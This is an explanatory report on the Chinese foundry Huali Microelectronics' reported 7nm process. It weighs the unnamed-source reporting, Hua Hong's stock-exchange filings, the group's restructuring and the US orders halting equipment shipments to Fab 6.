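# Huali Microelectronics' 7nm chipmaking process and the Chinese equipment behind it

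## The companies, the plant and what 7nm means

Huali Microelectronics is a contract chipmaker in Shanghai and part of Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaking group. In March 2026 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre (7nm) manufacturing process. Dawn ran the story as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). If the report is right, Huali will be the second company in China able to make chips of this class, which includes processors for artificial intelligence. Huali has published nothing about the process. Reuters could not establish how the company had achieved it, how efficiently the line runs or which major equipment suppliers were involved, so any answers to these questions have to come from indirect evidence.

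### The companies

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design and sell. Its factories are called fabs. TSMC of Taiwan is by far the largest foundry, and other chipmakers' processes are usually compared with TSMC's.

The Hua Hong group dates from 1996, when the Chinese government was trying to build up a national chip industry. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* ranks it sixth among the world's foundries, with annual revenue of $4.5 billion. Huali, part of the group, makes logic chips (such as processors, rather than memory) at two Shanghai fabs. Fab 5 runs older processes, from 55nm to 40nm. Fab 6, the site of the reported 7nm work, is the most advanced of the group's seven fabs and makes 28nm and 22nm chips, according to the company's website. Hua Hong Semiconductor, a listed sister company, announced in December 2025 that it planned to buy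 a controlling stake in Huali.

SMIC, which is partly state-owned, is China's largest foundry and the third-largest in the world. It had revenue of about $9.3 billion in 2025, and until Huali's process came to light it was the only Chinese company known to make 7nm chips. Huawei, the telecommunications and smartphone company, designs its own processors and depends on Chinese fabs to make them. Three of Reuters' sources said Huawei had worked with Huali on 7nm. SMIC makes its 7nm chips on machines from ASML, a Dutch company whose equipment prints circuit patterns onto silicon.

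### One cycle through the fab

Chips start as a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across and less than a millimetre thick. The fab builds many copies of the same chip on it side by side, and each copy is a die. How many fit depends on the size of the chip. A phone processor of about 100 square millimetres fits some 640 times. Nvidia's A100, an AI processor from 2020 that TSMC made on its 7nm process, measures 826 square millimetres and fits about 60 times. Yield is the share of those dies that work. (Reuters describes it as the number of good chips per wafer, which is the same thing expressed as a count.)

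The circuit goes up in layers, and most layers repeat roughly the same cycle.

1. **Deposit.** A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film of insulator, metal or silicon. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react at the surface and leave a solid behind. Where the film has to be only a few atoms thick and very even, fabs use atomic layer deposition, which adds roughly one layer of atoms at a time.
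2. **Print.** A machine called a track spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, over the film. The wafer then goes into a scanner, which shines light through a mask carrying the pattern for that layer and shrinks the image onto the resist, one patch of the wafer after another. This is lithography. Back in the track, a developing fluid washes away part of the resist and leaves a stencil.
3. **Etch.** In a plasma etcher, a reactive, electrically charged gas eats away the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare.
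4. **Clean.** Stripping and wet-cleaning machines remove the leftover resist, etching residue and stray particles.
5. **Polish.** A chemical-mechanical polisher presses the wafer against a rotating pad with an abrasive slurry. The surface has to be flat, because the next exposure would otherwise be out of focus.
6. **Measure.** Metrology and inspection machines check line widths, look for defects and measure overlay, which is how accurately the new pattern lines up with the one beneath it.

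In real production, some layers skip the polish, and chipmakers measure the wafer at several points in the cycle. The layers that form the transistors also need ion implanters, which shoot atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, and furnaces or lamps to heat the wafer afterwards. A 7nm wafer goes through dozens of these cycles, with roughly a thousand steps in total over two or three months.

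Yield depends heavily on the number of steps. If each of 1,000 steps spares 99.9% of dies, only 37% survive to the end (0.999^1000). At 99.99% per step, 90% survive. Steps in a real fab are not identical or independent, but the arithmetic helps explain why a fab manager hesitates to replace a proven machine with a new one that is very slightly worse. Different steps also use different machines, so a production line can be partly Chinese-made. A fab could buy its cleaning machines at home and all its scanners abroad.

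### What the label means

Nanometre labels identify generations of manufacturing technology and do not give the size of every feature (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Nothing on a 7nm chip has to measure 7 nanometres. On TSMC's first 7nm process, for example, the most tightly packed metal wires repeat every 40 nanometres. Each manufacturer also picks its own labels. The blog post *tsmc ramps 7nm and details technology* (2018) describes Intel's "10nm" process as comparable in transistor density to the foundries' "7nm" processes.

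A new process generation gives customers more transistors in the same area, and those transistors are faster or use less power. TSMC said in its 2018 annual report that its 7nm process offered about 35% more speed or 65% less power than its 16nm process, with more than three times the logic density. Huali's process could be better or worse than TSMC's and still be called 7nm, and outsiders can't tell which until someone measures a chip.

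Moving to 7nm is a large jump for Fab 6. TSMC and SMIC first went through a 16nm or 14nm generation, where they learned to mass-produce FinFETs, transistors in which the current runs through a thin upright fin of silicon. Huali's public list of processes stops at 22nm, which suggests it is skipping that generation.

According to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*, 7nm chips are used in phones, artificial intelligence, server processors, graphics processors, cryptocurrency mining, network equipment, games consoles and cars. heise online suggests Huali might focus on AI processors, because cost matters less there than in phones. That seems a reasonable guess, since the line has a small output and its yield will probably be poor at first.

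### How far behind 7nm is

The most advanced process in volume production in late 2026 is 2nm, which TSMC started producing at that scale in the fourth quarter of 2025. A 7nm fab is three generations behind, because the 5nm and 3nm generations came in between. TSMC's 7nm process entered volume production in the second quarter of 2018, about seven and a half years before its 2nm process. Huali's lag is longer, because its first 7nm capacity was due only at the end of 2026.

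Leading-edge chipmaking is still advancing, though not by a full generation every year. TSMC's next process, A16, is essentially its 2nm technology with the power wiring moved to the back of the wafer, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese account of the roadmap TSMC presented in Munich in November. The next full generation, A14, is due in 2028.

The 7nm process is three generations behind the newest one but is not obsolete. TSMC (2026), which counts 7nm and newer processes as "advanced", earned 11% of its wafer revenue from 7nm in the second quarter of 2026. The 2nm process brought in 3% that quarter and, by Nordqvist's account, 8% in the next, when the company's total revenue reached $46.7 billion. If 7nm roughly held its share, TSMC earned over $4 billion from it in that later quarter, about as much as Hua Hong Group earns from everything it makes in a year.

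### Two kinds of light

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure depends mainly on the wavelength of its light. The usual formula for the narrowest line in a dense pattern is

*half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA*

where half-pitch is half the distance at which the lines repeat, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k₁ is a factor for everything else, which cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

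Immersion DUV machines shine 193-nanometre deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water allows an NA of 1.35, for which the formula gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. EUV machines use extreme-ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres. Glass and air both absorb this light, so the machines must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. With the standard NA of 0.33, the limit is about 10 nanometres. TSMC's 40-nanometre wire spacing means a half-pitch of 20 nanometres, which is too small for a single immersion exposure but well above the EUV limit.

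A chipmaker without EUV can build one fine pattern out of several coarser ones, a technique called multi-patterning. TSMC's original 7nm process worked that way. EUV arrived with a later version, N7+, which TSMC described in October 2019 as the first EUV process to deliver customer products in high volume. A foundry has therefore already made 7nm chips profitably without EUV, which is why the Reuters report is believable at all.

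Chinese fabs have immersion scanners but lack EUV scanners because of export controls. ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC ordered one in 2018 for $120 million, but it never arrived because the US government pressed the Netherlands to stop the sale. ASML did sell immersion scanners to Chinese customers for years, as the ordinary tool for older processes such as 28nm, and those machines are still in the fabs. The restrictions have since been extended to the better immersion models. According to heise online, the dividing line is an overlay accuracy of 1.5 nanometres, while ASML's best machines now achieve less than 1. This limit is a handicap for a fab that has to place several exposures on top of one another.

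### From development to volume production

News reports tend to use "production" for any work done on a wafer. The word covers four different activities, and TSMC's 7nm process is a convenient example for distinguishing them because its dates are public.

*Process development* means finding a sequence of steps that produces working transistors and wires. Engineers run test wafers, often with large blocks of memory on them, because memory repeats one small cell millions of times, which makes faults easy to locate. In June 2016, TSMC had a 256-megabit memory chip with "double-digit yields", according to a company statement reported in *tsmc ramps 7nm and details technology*. Double-digit can mean as little as 10%, so most of the dies may still have been failing.

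*Tape-out* is when a customer hands over a finished design so that the foundry can make masks and a first physical version. Each tape-out is for one chip, so a foundry keeps receiving them for as long as customers design for its process. TSMC had received tape-outs for more than ten 7nm products by the end of 2017, before volume production began. A tape-out shows that a customer thinks the process is worth the money and trouble, but not that the chip works. The first version often needs changes.

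*Test production*, which TSMC calls risk production, means making real products on an unproven process. The customer accepts the risk that many of the dies will fail. TSMC started risk production at 7nm in April 2017, according to the same blog post.

*Volume production* begins when the process is stable enough to deliver chips on schedule and at an acceptable cost. TSMC reached this stage in the second quarter of 2018, about a year after it started risk production and two years after the memory chip.

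A gap of about a year between risk production and volume production is fairly normal for TSMC. *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) gives 2027 for A14's risk production. Chips then take more time to reach the market. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4* reported that A16's development was complete by August 2026, but IT之家 expects the first products about a year after the production ramp begins around the end of 2026. Huali lacks TSMC's freedom to buy any machine on the market, so these intervals are better read as a best case for Huali than as a forecast.

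Coverage of Huali has blurred the stages of bringing a chipmaking process into production. Dawn's headline says the company "readies" 7nm production, while heise online's says it "starts" production, though both articles draw on the same Reuters reporting. Dawn's article has a subheading about test production, but the paragraphs under it describe research that began in 2025, a tape-out by the Chinese graphics-chip designer Biren, and a plan for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. If those details are accurate, Huali was somewhere between process development and test production in March 2026, and volume production was still a plan.

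## What unnamed sources told reporters

Almost everything outsiders know about Huali's 7nm process comes from one Reuters article by Fanny Potkin, dated 16 March 2026. Potkin appears to have spoken to five people, and they did not all vouch for every claim.

| What Reuters reported | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|
| Huali is readying a 7nm process at its Shanghai plant | Four people familiar with the matter |
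| Huawei has collaborated with it on 7nm | Three of the sources |
| Huali plans an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and more later | Two of the sources |
| Biren is using the line for tape-out | One of the sources |
| Research at Fab 6 began in 2025 with support from Chinese equipment suppliers, including SiCarrier, which tested its equipment in Shenzhen that year | "A separate source" |

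Four sources is a decent number for a story of this kind only if they know things independently of each other, and Reuters gave no hint of where they work. Four engineers at Fab 6 would be in a good position to know, but four people at suppliers or investment funds might all have heard it from the same person. The smaller source counts lower in the table don't mean the other sources disagreed, since someone who knows about Huawei's role may never have seen a capacity plan.

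The claim about Chinese equipment is among the most weakly sourced. It rests on one person, apparently not one of the original four, who said Huali had "support" from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed equipment maker. That could mean SiCarrier sold Huali machines, lent it engineers or tried out a prototype for it. The only specific activity Reuters attributed to SiCarrier was testing its equipment at an unnamed facility in Shenzhen, about 1,200 km from Fab 6. Reuters did not report that any SiCarrier machine was in Fab 6, and said it could not determine Huali's major equipment suppliers, method or efficiency.

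No one confirmed or denied the story. Hua Hong Group, Huali, Hua Hong Semiconductor, Huawei, SiCarrier and Biren did not respond to Reuters. ASML said it does not comment on questions about deliveries, so it remains unclear whether its scanners are in the production line. Hua Hong Semiconductor's shares rose 12% that day. Investors seem to have believed the report, but there is no sign that they knew more than other readers.

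### An earlier report from Nikkei

According to Reuters, nobody had previously reported Hua Hong's work on a 7nm process, but Nikkei Asia had published part of the story three weeks earlier. In Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, three people said that Hua Hong, until then a maker of mature chips, had joined SMIC's efforts to make advanced ones. Central and local governments were demanding that the big chipmakers raise domestic production. One of the people added that Huawei had given Hua Hong some technical support. Reuters published a summary of this article, *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), on 25 February.

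Nikkei Asia listed Hua Hong among several companies that were "expanding or aiming to start" production at the 7nm or even 5nm level. It did not mention Huali or Fab 6, or describe how far Hua Hong had got. Potkin added the plant, the process, the customer and the date.

The two newsrooms agree that Hua Hong was moving into advanced chips and that Huawei was helping. They may share some sources, but two competing organisations reached similar conclusions within a month, which makes it less likely that the whole story came from one person's rumour. Nikkei Asia's article does not corroborate the claims about SiCarrier, Biren or the capacity target.

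### How the story changed in retelling

Much of the other coverage of Huali's process retells Potkin's article without new reporting on the production line, so it does not independently confirm the article's claims. Some of the retellings also changed those claims.

Several outlets described the process as closer to production than Reuters' sources had. Reuters' own wording was somewhat ambiguous, since Potkin wrote first that Hua Hong "has developed" the technology and then that Huali "is readying" the process. Reuters also wrote the subheading about test production that Dawn printed. Another website ran the same text under a stronger headline, *China's No. 2 Chipmaker to Begin Producing 7-Nanometer AI Chips* (Reuters, 2026). The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* goes further than heise online's "starts" by presenting the work as finished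 in its headline, though its text describes Huali as still preparing.

Later coverage also exaggerated the role of Chinese equipment. The Polish trade site Brandsit went furthest in *China is arming itself with AI chips. Hua Hong implements 7nm technology*, which took the partnerships with suppliers such as SiCarrier as a sign that China was building a manufacturing ecosystem "isolated from Western supply chains". Nothing in Reuters' article supports this. Reuters reported that Chinese suppliers helped with the research, which is compatible with a production line that uses mostly foreign machines. In April the US government ordered American toolmakers to halt certain shipments to Fab 6, which would have served little purpose if the fab no longer depended on them. Brandsit also wrote that Huawei was working with Hua Hong on lithographic processes, whereas Reuters' sources had spoken only of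 7nm technologies in general.

Other changes to Reuters' account are smaller. In *China builds Nvidia-TSMC alternative*, Aliyeva (2026) gave Huawei a "pivotal role" in the development and wrote of "early customers", where Reuters had named only Biren. In *China's Hua Hong reportedly develops 7nm process*, Li wrote that Huali's listed sister company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, was preparing the process, rather than Huali itself.

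TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) retold the story without exaggerating it. It kept the word "preparing", attributed the details to Reuters' sources and said that the plan, "if realized", would make Huali China's second 7nm chipmaker.

### Did Huali adopt SMIC's process?

heise online called it "plausible" that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's 7nm process. It gave no source for this, and neither Reuters nor Nikkei Asia reported anything of the kind. It is an inference, though not a silly one.

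The timetable is the best argument that Huali got know-how from elsewhere. If research began in 2025 and the first capacity is due by the end of 2026, Huali has less than two years. TSMC needed about that long just to get from a working memory chip to volume production, and it already had experience with FinFETs, which Huali apparently lacked. Huali probably couldn't keep to that schedule from scratch, so it probably had outside know-how, unless the research started earlier than Reuters' source thought.

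SMIC is an obvious candidate, as the only other Chinese company with a 7nm process. It also has experience moving that process between sites. Three people told Nikkei Asia that Liang Mong-Song, SMIC's co-chief executive, had guided the effort to replicate its Shanghai approach at its Beijing plants. Huawei has worked with both SMIC and Huali.

On the other hand, SMIC was copying its process to its own plants. Hua Hong is a competitor, and no source has described a licence or any other arrangement between the two, though government pressure might overcome their rivalry. Nikkei Asia's statement that Hua Hong had "joined" SMIC's efforts could equally mean that the two companies are working together or that both are now doing the same thing separately. Huawei may also have contributed its own know-how, or Huali may have hired experienced engineers. In either case, Huali would not be running SMIC's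 process. Someone could test heise online's guess by taking a Huali chip apart and comparing its dimensions with those of an SMIC chip.

heise online made a second inference, that Hua Hong might be using older ASML scanners. This one is better founded. Chinese lithography machines are currently good enough only for processes down to 28nm, according to heise online, and Fab 6 very likely had immersion scanners for its 28nm and 22nm chips before the 7nm work began. But this too is reasoning about what Huali would need, and no source has described the scanners in the building.

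### Huawei as a customer

Reuters' March sources described Huawei as a collaborator, which could mean anything from a few visiting engineers to a jointly developed process. A second Reuters article, by Karen Freifeld on 28 April, reported a more definite role: Huawei was planning to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. That article is mainly about the US order to toolmakers, and The Standard in Hong Kong ran a version titled *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*.

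Freifeld attributed this to "other sources", not the two people who had described the US order. The article does not specify how many sources there were, which chips were involved, the share of production or a date. Potkin contributed reporting, so some of these sources may have already talked to Reuters for the March story. Huawei, SMIC and Hua Hong did not immediately respond.

The plan makes commercial sense because Huawei could use a second foundry even if its yields were worse than SMIC's. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise to about $12 billion in 2026, from $7.5 billion in 2025. SMIC makes Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 950PR. Huawei was aiming for roughly 750,000 of them in 2026, which would probably still fall short of demand. Foreign competition was also weak. The US had licensed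 Nvidia to sell its H200 processor in China, but as of that article Nvidia had not delivered any, because the US and Chinese governments had set contradictory conditions.

SMIC, however, makes the 950PR on a process it calls N+3, which Nikkei Asia describes as an enhanced version of 7nm that is supposed to perform like 5nm. Huali's process is plain 7nm, according to Reuters. Engineers lay out a chip for the rules of a particular process, such as how close together two wires may run. To move the chip to a different process, they have to redo much of the layout, make new masks and test the result again. To use Huali, Huawei would therefore have to redesign the 950PR, send Huali an older or simpler chip, or wait until Huali has something close to N+3. Huawei's older designs would be much easier to move if Huali's process were a copy of SMIC's 7nm, which gives Huawei a reason to want such a copy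 but is not evidence that one exists.

### Biren's tape-out

The US government put Biren on a trade blacklist in 2023, and the company lost access to TSMC's manufacturing shortly afterwards.

Two people told Nikkei Asia that Chinese central and local governments help decide how much of the country's advanced capacity each chip designer gets. Huawei gets the most support, followed by a group of companies that includes Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Sugon, Moore Threads and MetaX. Nikkei Asia did not name Biren. If Biren has low priority at SMIC, a new foundry in its home city would be attractive, even with an unproven line.

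Reuters did not report which chip Biren had sent to Huali. The broker CMB International wrote in a 2026 note that Biren had started mass production of two versions of its BR166 processor in August 2025 and a third in December. Those dates are too early for a line whose development only began in 2025, so Biren must have had another source for those chips. Biren's next-generation BR20X is a better candidate. According to the same note, Biren had finished its early design work in 2025 and was now doing the physical design and verification that come before tape-out.

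This doesn't quite match Reuters' account. Physical design means laying out the chip for a particular foundry's process, so Biren had presumably chosen a foundry by then, but it had not yet handed over the design. The source may have been imprecise, and Biren may only have been preparing its tape-out at Huali in March. Biren may also have handed over the BR20X between the source's remarks and the end of the year, or sent Huali a small test chip first, which is a common way to try out a new process. Or the BR20X may have nothing to do with Huali.

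The chip was not on the market by the summer. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, Biren showed a design that links up to 1,024 processors optically. Caixin's *Biren Unveils 1,024-GPU Optical Super Node Architecture* (2026) described the BR2xx boards the design would use as "upcoming". The Bamboo Works, writing about Biren's projected results for the first half of 2026, listed the BR20X among the next-generation products that Biren would have to keep investing in. The company spent nearly 1.48 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue for the year.

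### The year-end target

Two sources told Reuters that the line's capacity was "a few thousand wafers per month". Capacity is the number of wafers the line could process if it ran full, and a new line can have capacity long before it produces many good chips.

The number is small for the industry. heise online put TSMC's total at around 1.3 million wafers a month, including those made with older processes. It would matter more within China, which was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month at the time of Nikkei Asia's report and wanted to reach 100,000 in one to two years. (Nikkei Asia didn't specify that the target was monthly, but Tom's Hardware did.) If "a few thousand" means 3,000, Huali would add at least 15% to China's advanced wafer output at the time.

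heise online expected the capacity to be enough mainly for small-scale production. That is probably right for a company of Huawei's size, but less so for Biren. At about 60 dies the size of an Nvidia A100 per wafer, 3,000 wafers have room for 180,000. If only one in five worked, Huali would still get 36,000 large AI chips a month out of a full line.

It is unclear whether Huali is on course for this. Freifeld's April article, the latest on the line itself that a brief search found, repeated the target from March but did not mention any progress. The search found no later report that Huali had installed the capacity, postponed it or delivered a 7nm chip to anyone, or that Huawei had begun to move production.

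This is weak evidence that the plan has stalled. Chinese chipmakers tend to keep quiet about this kind of work, and an executive with direct knowledge of SMIC told Nikkei Asia that even SMIC does not explicitly describe any of its facilities as "advanced". Finished chips would also take a long time to appear. Tom's Hardware cited a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs around eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascend processors, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes. If Huali is as slow as SMIC, wafers started in December 2026 will not become finished processors until August 2027.

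## What Hua Hong's stock-exchange filings show

Hua Hong Semiconductor, the group's listed company, bought a Huali business that makes chips at 40nm and older. Everything more advanced stayed in an unlisted part of the group. Reuters' March article linked the 7nm work to this purchase, so readers could easily conclude that the listed company was buying the 7nm line or raising money for it, but the deal documents show that it was doing neither.

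Hua Hong's filings are on the record, unlike the accounts from Reuters' unnamed sources. The most useful is Hua Hong Semiconductor's May 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, which answers nine sets of questions about the purchase, none of them about 7nm. The company's financial adviser, lawyers and accountants each checked the answers in their own field.

### How Huali was split in two

Until August 2025, Shanghai Huali Microelectronics ran Fab 5 and owned a subsidiary, Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing. The shareholders then divided the company. According to the audit report by Da Hua Certified Public Accountants (2026), Huali Microelectronics kept its 300 mm fab at 568 Gaosi Road, along with the fab's staff, assets and debts, and transferred its shareholdings in other companies to a new company, which the report calls only "Company A".

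The exchange asked whether other companies in the group would still compete with the listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, after the purchase. Hua Hong Semiconductor replied with a list of 15 group companies, two of them identified only as "Company A" and "Company B". It said that, outside the listed business, only Company A and its subsidiaries make chips for customers, and that all their processes are below 40nm.

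| | Listed company after the purchase | Company A and its subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | 40nm and older | Below 40nm |
| Main products | Specialty chips, such as power-management chips, flash memory and image sensors | Logic chips built for higher performance |
| Fabs | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | Fab 6, by elimination |

Fab 6's place in the table is an inference, because the reply's answers on the group's structure, technology and fundraising mention neither Fab 6 nor 7nm. Of the group's seven fabs, the listed company already owned five and bought Fab 5, which leaves Fab 6. Fab 6's published processes are also below 40nm.

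Huali Integrated Circuit probably operates Fab 6. It is the only chipmaker on Company A's side named in the reply, and it already processes image-sensor wafers for Huali Microelectronics, so it has a working production line. Company B can't be ruled out, since the reply describes its business in exactly the same words.

The company legally called Huali Microelectronics therefore almost certainly no longer owns the reported 7nm line. Reuters' use of the name is understandable, because Huali's website presents Fab 5 and Fab 6 together and the 7nm research may have begun before the split. Investors who bought Hua Hong Semiconductor's shares because of the Reuters report got only a very small interest in the 7nm work. One of Hua Hong Semiconductor's subsidiaries owned 2.5% of Huali before the split and received the same share of Company A. If the subsidiary still has that stake in Company A,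 the stake is the listed company's only visible interest in the advanced business.

### What the listed company bought

When Hua Hong Semiconductor listed its shares in Shanghai in 2023, its parent promised to end the competition between the company and Huali, since both made 65/55nm and 40nm chips for outside customers. The purchase fulfils that promise, so it can be explained without 7nm.

Hua Hong Semiconductor announced on 31 December 2025 that it would pay 8.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for 97.5% of Huali Microelectronics, according to TrendForce's *China’s Chip Consolidation Heats Up* (2026). A Hua Hong subsidiary already held the other 2.5%. Hua Hong received the securities regulator's approval on 8 July 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *华虹宏力：发行股份购买华力微97.4988%股权获证监会批复* (2026). *收购华力微！“半导体巨头”华虹宏力股本完成变更，12英寸产能迎来补强* (黄, 2026) reported that the stake was transferred on 3 September and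 that the new shares were registered by 9 September.

The buyer changed its name to Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor (华虹宏力 in Chinese) in June 2026. In its half-year report, published under the new name (华虹宏力, 2026), the company still expected the deal to close in the third quarter, so the report's figures do not include Huali.

The business Hua Hong acquired can process 38,000 wafers a month, about ten times the "few thousand" that Reuters' sources expected from the 7nm line. In 2025 the fab ran at 103% of its nominal capacity making image sensors, radio chips, flash memory and display drivers, so it had no spare capacity for other work.

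Its research budget also shows no sign of a hidden 7nm project. According to the reply, the company spent 245 million yuan (about $35 million) on research in 2025, a quarter less than the year before, and all of it went to logic and radio chips, high-voltage chips and flash memory. A 7nm process would cost far more to develop. The company's equipment is also old, and much of its cost has been written off, partly because the company has made no large investments recently.

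The sellers were Hua Hong Group and three state-backed investment funds. They received new shares in the listed company rather than cash, so the sale itself gave Company A no money to spend on machines. Hua Hong Group must hold its new shares for 36 months, while one of the funds could sell after six months.

### Where the new money goes

Alongside the purchase, the listed company sought to raise up to 7.56 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) by selling shares to other investors. One of the projects to be funded is called "technology upgrade", which might suggest that the money is meant for 7nm. In its reply, the company breaks the sum down as follows.

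| Use | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| New production line for image sensors | 2.53 |
| Replacing and upgrading existing equipment | 0.77 |
| Developing a process for power-management chips | 0.56 |
| Working capital and advisers' fees | 3.02 |
| Repaying debt | 0.68 |

The image-sensor line is for back-side illumination, in which the fab thins the wafer so that light can enter from the back, where no wiring blocks it. Huali Microelectronics can't do this step and has been paying Huali Integrated Circuit to do it. The new line, due in 2027, will end that arrangement. The 0.77 billion yuan for existing equipment will replace worn-out machines and clear bottlenecks in a fab that has been running for years.

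None of the five items is for 7nm. The last two are the vaguest and together make up almost half the total, but the reply reserves them for the listed company and its wholly owned subsidiaries, which do not include Company A.

Money could reach the advanced side by one small route. For the new sensor line, Huali Microelectronics plans to buy some of Huali Integrated Circuit's machines, which originally cost 559 million yuan but may sell for much less used. Huali Integrated Circuit could spend the proceeds on anything, including 7nm, and if the machines are in Fab 6, removing them would free some floor space there. According to the reply, the purchase is meant to end the regular payments between the two companies, which is reason enough to make it.

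On 4 December 2026, Guotai Haitong, the financial adviser, published its report on how the deal had been carried out. The report gives the same ceiling for the fundraising and notes that the purchase of Huali did not depend on raising the money.

### The capital increase of April 2025

On 30 April 2025, less than four months before the split, three shareholders put a much larger sum into Huali Microelectronics as new capital. The company history at the front of Da Hua's audit report lists the investment without the amount, which can be worked out from the shareholdings.

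One of Huali's older investors, the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Fund, had contributed 8.8 billion yuan of registered capital (the amount shareholders commit to a company) in 2016. It did not take part in the 2025 round, so its percentage fell as the total grew:

- before the round, 8.8 billion was 30.98% of the total, so the total was about 28.4 billion yuan;
- after the round, 8.8 billion was 15.72% of the total, so the total was about 56.0 billion yuan.

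The shareholders therefore added about 27.6 billion yuan (almost $4 billion) and roughly doubled the company's registered capital. The same calculation gives about 20 billion yuan from Hua Hong Group, 4.5 billion from a Shanghai state fund and 2.8 billion from the second phase of China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund.

After the split, Huali Microelectronics kept Fab 5 and 2.04 billion yuan of this registered capital. The other 53.9 billion, or 96%, went to Company A.

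Reuters' source said the 7nm research at Fab 6 began the same year. The capital increase is more than three times the amount raised alongside the purchase, and it is the best circumstantial evidence in the filings that the group was preparing something expensive below 40nm. It does not show that the group was preparing for 7nm, because a large expansion of 28nm production would look the same in these accounts. Company B may also be a separate project with its own needs. Shareholders can pay in registered capital over several years, so the money may not all have arrived in 2025.

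### Spare parts and export controls

The exchange also asked why Huali Microelectronics held so much inventory. Part of the answer was that the company had been stockpiling spare parts for its machines in case trade conflicts cut off the supply. At the end of 2025 it held spare parts worth 299 million yuan (about $43 million), close to a quarter of its inventory. By the end of March 2026 it had used more than half of its year-end stock of materials and parts, and most of what remained was spare parts, which the reply calls a strategic reserve.

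These parts are for Fab 5, so we can't tell from them which machines Fab 6 uses, but the stockpile is evidence that even an old production line is exposed to a supply cut-off. A fab making 40nm chips needs no EUV scanner and none of the best immersion models, yet Fab 5's managers were worried enough to hold tens of millions of dollars' worth of parts in reserve. They were already stockpiling well before the US order of April 2026 against Fab 6. The reply does not identify the suppliers, but fear of international trade conflict makes sense only if many of the parts come from abroad. Fab 6 would have at least as much reason to keep such a reserve if its 7nm line relies on foreign machines, but whether it has one is unknown.

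The listed company's half-year report describes the same dependence in general terms. 华虹宏力 buys a large part of its main production equipment and raw materials from suppliers outside mainland China. It says that it has always complied with export controls but cannot rule out changes to them that would restrict its production. It describes tighter controls as a future possibility and does not mention the April order. The omission is understandable because the order concerned a fab that the listed company does not own.

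### Why 7nm does not appear

Company A's business is "below 40nm", which covers the 28nm and 22nm processes Huali openly offers, as well as 14nm and 7nm. The description would be accurate whether or not the 7nm line exists. It was also enough for the company's purpose of showing that the two halves of the group make different things.

The accounts are no more revealing, because they leave out Company A's spending. Da Hua audited what it calls simulated financial statements, which treat the split as if it had happened at the start of 2024. This is a sensible way to show a buyer what it is getting, but if the group spent billions on 7nm research in 2025, none of it would appear, and nor would Company A's spending in 2024. Company A is unlisted and does not have to answer to the exchange as Hua Hong Semiconductor did.

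In its reply, the company argued that investors settle a fab's processes when they fund it, and that going below 40nm takes simultaneous advances in deposition, etching and lithography. Taken literally, this would rule out a 7nm line at Fab 6, because a fab built for 28nm could never make 7nm chips. But the company was trying to prove that its fabs and Company A's can't do each other's work, so it had a reason to make the boundaries sound rigid. A more believable reading is that Fab 6 could not have moved to 7nm without a good deal of new equipment.

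The exchange came close to the subject only once, when it asked Guotai Haitong to look into any media challenges to the deal. The adviser reported that there had been none. Reuters had published its article about two months earlier, but that article was about a manufacturing process and did not dispute the terms of the purchase, so the adviser's answer doesn't deny it.

The withheld names are harder to interpret. Hua Hong had an obvious motive to keep Company A's name out of a public document, since the US government names specific Chinese chipmakers in its trade restrictions. Any Chinese company aiming to make chips below 40nm would have the same motive, even if it had got no further than 22nm.

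## What US orders to equipment makers show

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered American equipment makers to stop certain shipments to two Hua Hong sites, one of them Fab 6. The orders are good evidence that US officials took the 7nm work seriously and that Hua Hong was still buying American machines. They are much weaker evidence of which machines Huali uses to make 7nm wafers.

The department has not published the orders, so this evidence also starts with unnamed sources. Two people told Freifeld that the department had sent letters to "at least a handful of companies" in the week before her 28 April article. The letters covered tools and other materials bound for two sites where US officials believed Hua Hong might make China's most sophisticated chips. The sources believed the recipients included the leading American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The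 department declined to comment.

KLA came close to confirming this the next day. On its quarterly results call, an analyst asked about a letter, and management said they were still reviewing it, according to MarketBeat's *KLA Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. The software-generated summary links the letter to restrictions on Huawei and does not mention Hua Hong. It was very probably the same letter, given the date and Huawei's reported work with Huali.

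### How such a letter works

The Commerce Department uses an "is-informed" letter to tell a company that it now needs an export licence to send particular goods to particular places. The requirement takes effect without the months of drafting and review that a published rule needs. It binds only the company that receives the letter, so competitors without one can keep exporting under the ordinary rules.

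In *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the letters as an immediate ban. A supplier can still apply for a licence, but it has to hold the shipment while it waits, and the Commerce Department can refuse, so the practical difference is small.

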